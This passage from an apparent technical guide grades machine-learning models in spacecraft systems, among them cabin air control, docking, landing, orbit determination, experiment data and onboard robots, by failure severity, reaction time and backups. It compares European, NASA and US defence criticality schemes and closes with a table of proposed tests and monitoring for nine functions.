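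For the controller, engineers could have the model recommend commands during the same period while the existing controller runs the equipment. They would also need many simulated breakdowns, tests of the relay on real hardware, and a proof that the model cannot command a cycle outside the equipment's limits. Such a proof is realistic because the model has only a few measured inputs and its commands are simple numbers.

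### Docking, landing and orbit determination

A spacecraft 5 metres from a station and closing at 0.1 m/s will make contact in 50 seconds. If it can brake at 0.01 m/s², it needs 10 seconds and half a metre to stop, so braking has to begin within 45 seconds. An automatic monitor that responds in 2 seconds has plenty of time, and an astronaut who takes 20 seconds to notice a problem and react has 25 seconds to spare. But if the display shows 7 metres instead of 5, the astronaut will overestimate the time available by 20 seconds, which uses up most of that margin.

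Docking requires contact, so the hazard is contact that is too fast or in the wrong place. The worst credible result is a hole in the station and the death of people inside. The category is the same whether or not the approaching spacecraft carries a crew, because the station does. The network belongs in category A, or in category B if an independent laser sensor can stop the approach.

As with the cabin controller, one backup does not satisfy the rule about two failures. If the network and the laser both gave wrong ranges, the spacecraft could still hit the station. The project needs a third protection, such as an astronaut who watches through a separate camera and can command a retreat. The network's operational design domain in the earlier example also has a lower limit of 10 metres, so the project would have to extend it or use another sensor for the final approach.

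An uncrewed lander 100 metres above the ground and falling at a constant 40 m/s would hit the ground in 2.5 seconds, a twentieth of the time in the docking example. Its worst credible failure is less severe, though, because a crash would lose the mission but kill nobody. A network that estimates the lander's height therefore starts in category B, and a compensating provision could lower it to C.

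That reduction may be impossible to justify near the ground. In the earlier landing example, the backup needed about 270 metres to stop from this speed. If detecting the error and starting the engine takes 2 seconds, the lander falls another 80 metres first, so detection has to begin above about 350 metres. A project can claim credit for a backup only if it works in the conditions where the model could fail, so a network that could fail below that height stays in category B. On a crewed lander, the same network would be in category A, which the ECSS handbook excludes.

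Routine orbit determination is much more forgiving. A model might use radio tracking to estimate a satellite's orbit so that antennas know where to point. In a low, nearly circular orbit, an error of 1 centimetre per second in the satellite's forward speed would make its predicted position wrong by about 2.6 kilometres after a day:

3 × 0.01 m/s × 86,400 s ≈ 2,600 m

The factor of 3 arises because a change in speed also changes the time the satellite takes to complete each orbit. The ground station may lose some data, but engineers can compare the prediction with the next tracking pass and correct it. The model is probably in category C, or D if a conventional program also calculates the orbit.

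The category rises if engineers use the estimate for something more dangerous. An error that only wastes antenna time on an ordinary day could cause the loss of a spacecraft that is approaching a planet and has one chance to fire its engine. It could kill people if a crewed station relied on the estimate to avoid another satellite. Projects therefore have to record which decisions depend on a model and repeat the grading when somebody finds a new use for its output.

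The available evidence also differs. Engineers can test an orbit model on archived tracking data and check its latest prediction against each new pass. For the docking network, they need labelled flight images, which are scarce, and tests of complete docking approaches. For the lander, they also need images with the right terrain and lighting, and with dust from the engines. They may be able to prove that a simple braking rule works, but not that the lander's network recognises every kind of ground.

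### Onboard experiments

The data classifier poses no danger to people, but it can lose an irreplaceable recording. If an experiment produces 2 gigabytes a day and the spacecraft has room for 60, it can keep rejected recordings for 30 days before overwriting them. Scientists can use that time to inspect a random sample and recover anything important. Losing much of the experiment's data would be major mission degradation, which puts the classifier in category C, though a reliable review before deletion could lower it to D. If the recordings were the whole purpose of the mission, as on a single flight past a comet, losing them would be loss of mission and the classifier would start in category B.

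A model that controls a furnace for melting metal samples is part of the same kind of payload, but the hazard is very different. Too little heat spoils the experiment, while too much could breach the sample container and release hot metal or toxic fumes into the cabin. If full power raises the temperature by 20 °C a minute and the container can withstand 100 °C above the planned temperature, the crew have five minutes to respond before it reaches that limit. The model starts in category A, but a thermal cut-out, which disconnects the heater at a fixed temperature without using software, would lower it to B. A second, separate way to cut the power would satisfy the rule about two failures.

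In a sealed gas sample, the pressure rises in proportion to the absolute temperature. A sample at 10 bar and 300 kelvin will reach 14 bar at 420 kelvin. If the container is safe only up to 14 bar, an error of more than 120 kelvin will exceed its limit. A relief valve can keep the container from bursting, but it has to release the gas somewhere. A little nitrogen in the cabin is harmless, but ammonia is poisonous. Two experiments with identical software could therefore need different protections because their containers hold different gases.

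The hazard from a free-flying robot depends on its mass and speed. A 10-kilogram robot moving at 0.5 m/s has 1.25 joules of kinetic energy, about the same as a 1-kilogram weight dropped from 13 centimetres. It could hurt an astronaut's eye or hand but is unlikely to kill anyone by impact alone. A 100-kilogram robot at 1 m/s has 50 joules and could crush someone against a wall. The worst credible result of the smaller robot failing is probably a temporarily disabling injury, which puts its steering model in category B, or in C if a separate sensor stops the robot near people. It would reach an astronaut 2 metres away in 4 seconds, so a person is not a dependable backup.

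Engineers can also limit the robot's speed by fitting fans too weak to push it any faster. This makes the worst failure less severe instead of adding a backup. Unlike a monitor, weak fans cannot fail to limit the speed, so such a design change is usually worth considering before any work on the model.

The name of a subsystem is a poor guide to its danger, as NASA's examples show. NASA's *Classification and Safety-Criticality* lists life support, docking and payload control as examples of Class A software on crewed missions. It also places a free-flyer project in Class A, but places the software for SAGE III, an atmospheric experiment on the space station, in Class B. For uncrewed missions, landing software and routine flight dynamics data are both in Class B, although normally only the landing software can destroy the spacecraft within seconds.

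NASA decides separately whether software is safety-critical, which helps to distinguish these cases. Its classes can also be stricter than the European categories for data. NASA excludes software from Class D if it could cause the loss of data from a space system, so a data classifier in European category D would have to be at least Class C under NASA's system.

### Whether severity alone should set the effort

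Under the usual rule, the severity of a failure determines how much work goes into preventing it. The rule is easy to explain, and it stops a team from arguing that a deadly failure deserves little attention because it seems unlikely. In the examples, it sorts functions reasonably well at the extremes, since a model that can kill the crew gets more scrutiny than one that can lose a recording.

A single scale based on severity works less well for the cases in between, because it cannot show which model needs the fastest monitor or the most testing of its backup. With suitable backups, the cabin controller and the docking network are both in category B, but the crew has hours to respond to a cabin controller failure and only 50 seconds to respond to a docking network failure. The lander's network allows by far the least time, yet it might be in a lower category than the cabin controller if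 its backup qualified.

Authority is the most obvious factor to add, because it separates a model that advises from one that acts. On the US Department of Defense's scale, the cabin controller would probably be in control category 2 (semi-autonomous), because it controls dangerous equipment but an independent mechanism has time to step in. The adviser would be in category 3 (redundant fault tolerant) if the crew used its forecast for critical decisions and had independent protection. For a failure that could kill the crew, these categories give the controller a software criticality index of 1, the strictest, and the adviser an index of 2. European standards account for this difference only through the definition of the function and the credit for backups.

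The European scheme similarly considers only whether a backup has enough time to react. Dividing the time available by the time the backup needs would be more informative. In the docking example, an automatic monitor and braking need about 12 of the 50 seconds, a ratio of about 4. With an astronaut who takes 20 seconds to react, the ratio falls to about 1.7. In the cabin, the crew would have about 17 hours between the alarm and the Apollo 13 level and might need half an hour to fit a canister, a ratio of about 34. A project could require a ratio of at least 2 before giving a backup any credit, which would exclude the astronaut in the docking example.

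The argument for including novelty is that experience reduces uncertainty. A neural network on its first flight and a type of controller that has flown for 20 years can have equally severe failures, but engineers know far more about how the controller fails. Novelty justifies asking for different evidence, such as a long period of shadow operation, more than it justifies a higher category. It should also matter less as engineers gain relevant experience with the model, whereas a fatal failure remains just as severe.

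The main objection is that every extra factor gives a project something else to bargain over. The team that pays for the checking often supplies the information that determines how much is needed. It may call a display "advisory" when the crew have no other information, assume that astronauts react quickly, or describe a new network as similar to one that has already flown. Each claim may be defensible, but together they could remove most of the checking.

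If reviewers add up scores, a harmless program can require more work than a potentially fatal one. Suppose they score severity from 1 to 4, and authority, reaction time and novelty from 1 to 3 each. A familiar program that displays the cabin's carbon dioxide level, and could contribute to a crew's death over several hours, scores 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7. A new classifier that immediately deletes unimportant data without human approval scores 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10.

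Supporters of extra factors can reply that severity is also negotiable. The cabin adviser is in category C if its function is described as "forecast trends", but in category A if it is described as "warn the crew" and nothing else warns them. Someone also has to decide which failures are credible. Using severity alone does not prevent negotiation, and may hide it in the wording of the function.

NASA's classes already depend on several factors, and its procedure limits bargaining. NASA chooses the higher class in doubtful cases, gives engineering and safety separate chains of authority for resolving disagreements, and leaves the final decision on definitions to its chief engineer. These safeguards probably matter more than the number of factors because they give people outside the project the power to refuse.

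A reasonable compromise is to let severity set the minimum work and use the other factors only to add to it or change its focus. A short reaction time would then require more tests of the monitor, and novelty would require shadow operation, but a long reaction time or a familiar design would not lower the category. A low-authority model could still get a lower category if it had an independent backup, which a reviewer can inspect and test. But requirements would tend to grow. If cautious reviewers add work to every model, a project may have too few people left to test the backups properly, so reviewers should have to name the failure that each addition would help prevent.

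### Nine functions graded

The table below applies this approach to the examples. It is a synthesis, not an existing standard. The times are illustrative, and a real project would have to replace them with its own. Under "Category", the first letter is the European category without the backup and the second is the category with it.

The test numbers are also proposals, because the European categories have no numerical targets. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent tests without a failure put the failure probability below about 1 in 100, and 3,000 put it below about 1 in 1,000. If the model and its backup each pass 3,000 tests and fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same occasion is below about 1 in a million. The project would have to support the assumption of independence by testing them together under glare, dust, power loss or anything else that could affect both.

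| Function | Worst credible failure | Time before harm | Backup | Category | Data | Tests | Proof | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin model advises crew; alarm stays | False warnings use up canisters | Days or weeks | Crew check the measured level | C / D | Telemetry that includes sleep, exercise and visitors | Replayed telemetry and simulated breakdowns | Not needed | Compare each forecast with the later reading |
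| Cabin model controls equipment | Carbon dioxide kills crew | 2 hours to NASA's limit; 18 to the Apollo 13 level | Sensor and relay; then alarm and canisters | A / B | The same, plus laboratory faults and a test set held by outsiders | 3,000 different simulated faults; shadow operation; relay tests | Commands stay within equipment limits | Independent carbon dioxide sensor |
| Docking with a crewed station | Collision kills crew | 50 seconds from 5 metres | Laser that stops the approach; then a crew command to retreat | A / B | Labelled flight images and a test set held by outsiders | 3,000 whole approaches, with a sample on flight hardware; laser tests | Backup keeps the spacecraft within its speed limit | Laser, speed limit and check for unfamiliar images |
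| Uncrewed landing | Loss of lander | 2.5 seconds from 100 metres at 40 m/s | Conventional height estimate, useful only above about 350 metres | B / B | Images of suitable terrain, light and dust | 3,000 whole descents, with a sample on flight hardware | Braking rule works from every permitted height and speed | Compare height estimates from the start of the descent |
| Routine orbit determination | Significant loss of data or fuel | Hours or days | Conventional calculation | C / D | Archived tracking data | Replay of past orbits, including manoeuvres | Not needed | Check each prediction at the next tracking pass |
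| Classifier for one experiment's data | Loss of unique recordings | 30 days until overwriting | Scientists review a sample before deletion | C / D | Labelled recordings that include rare events | Separate counts of lost and wrongly kept recordings | Not needed | Random sample of rejected recordings |
| Furnace control near crew | Fire or toxic release | 5 minutes | Thermal cut-out; then a separate power switch | A / B | Heating records for every type of sample, and a test set held by outsiders | 3,000 simulated runs; cut-out tests on the real furnace | Heater commands stay within limits | Independent thermometer |
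| Pressurised sample near crew | Container bursts or releases poison | Seconds to minutes | Relief valve with a safe outlet; then a heater cut-out | A / B | Pressure and temperature records for each substance, and a test set held by outsiders | 3,000 simulated runs; valve tests at full pressure | Commands stay within pressure limits | Independent pressure sensor |
| Small free-flying robot near crew | Temporarily disabling injury | 4 seconds from 2 metres | Separate sensor that stops the robot | B / C | Recordings from inside the station with people present | 300 approaches to dummies in varied positions | Speed limit allows the robot to stop in time | Distance sensor, with a stop switch for the crew |
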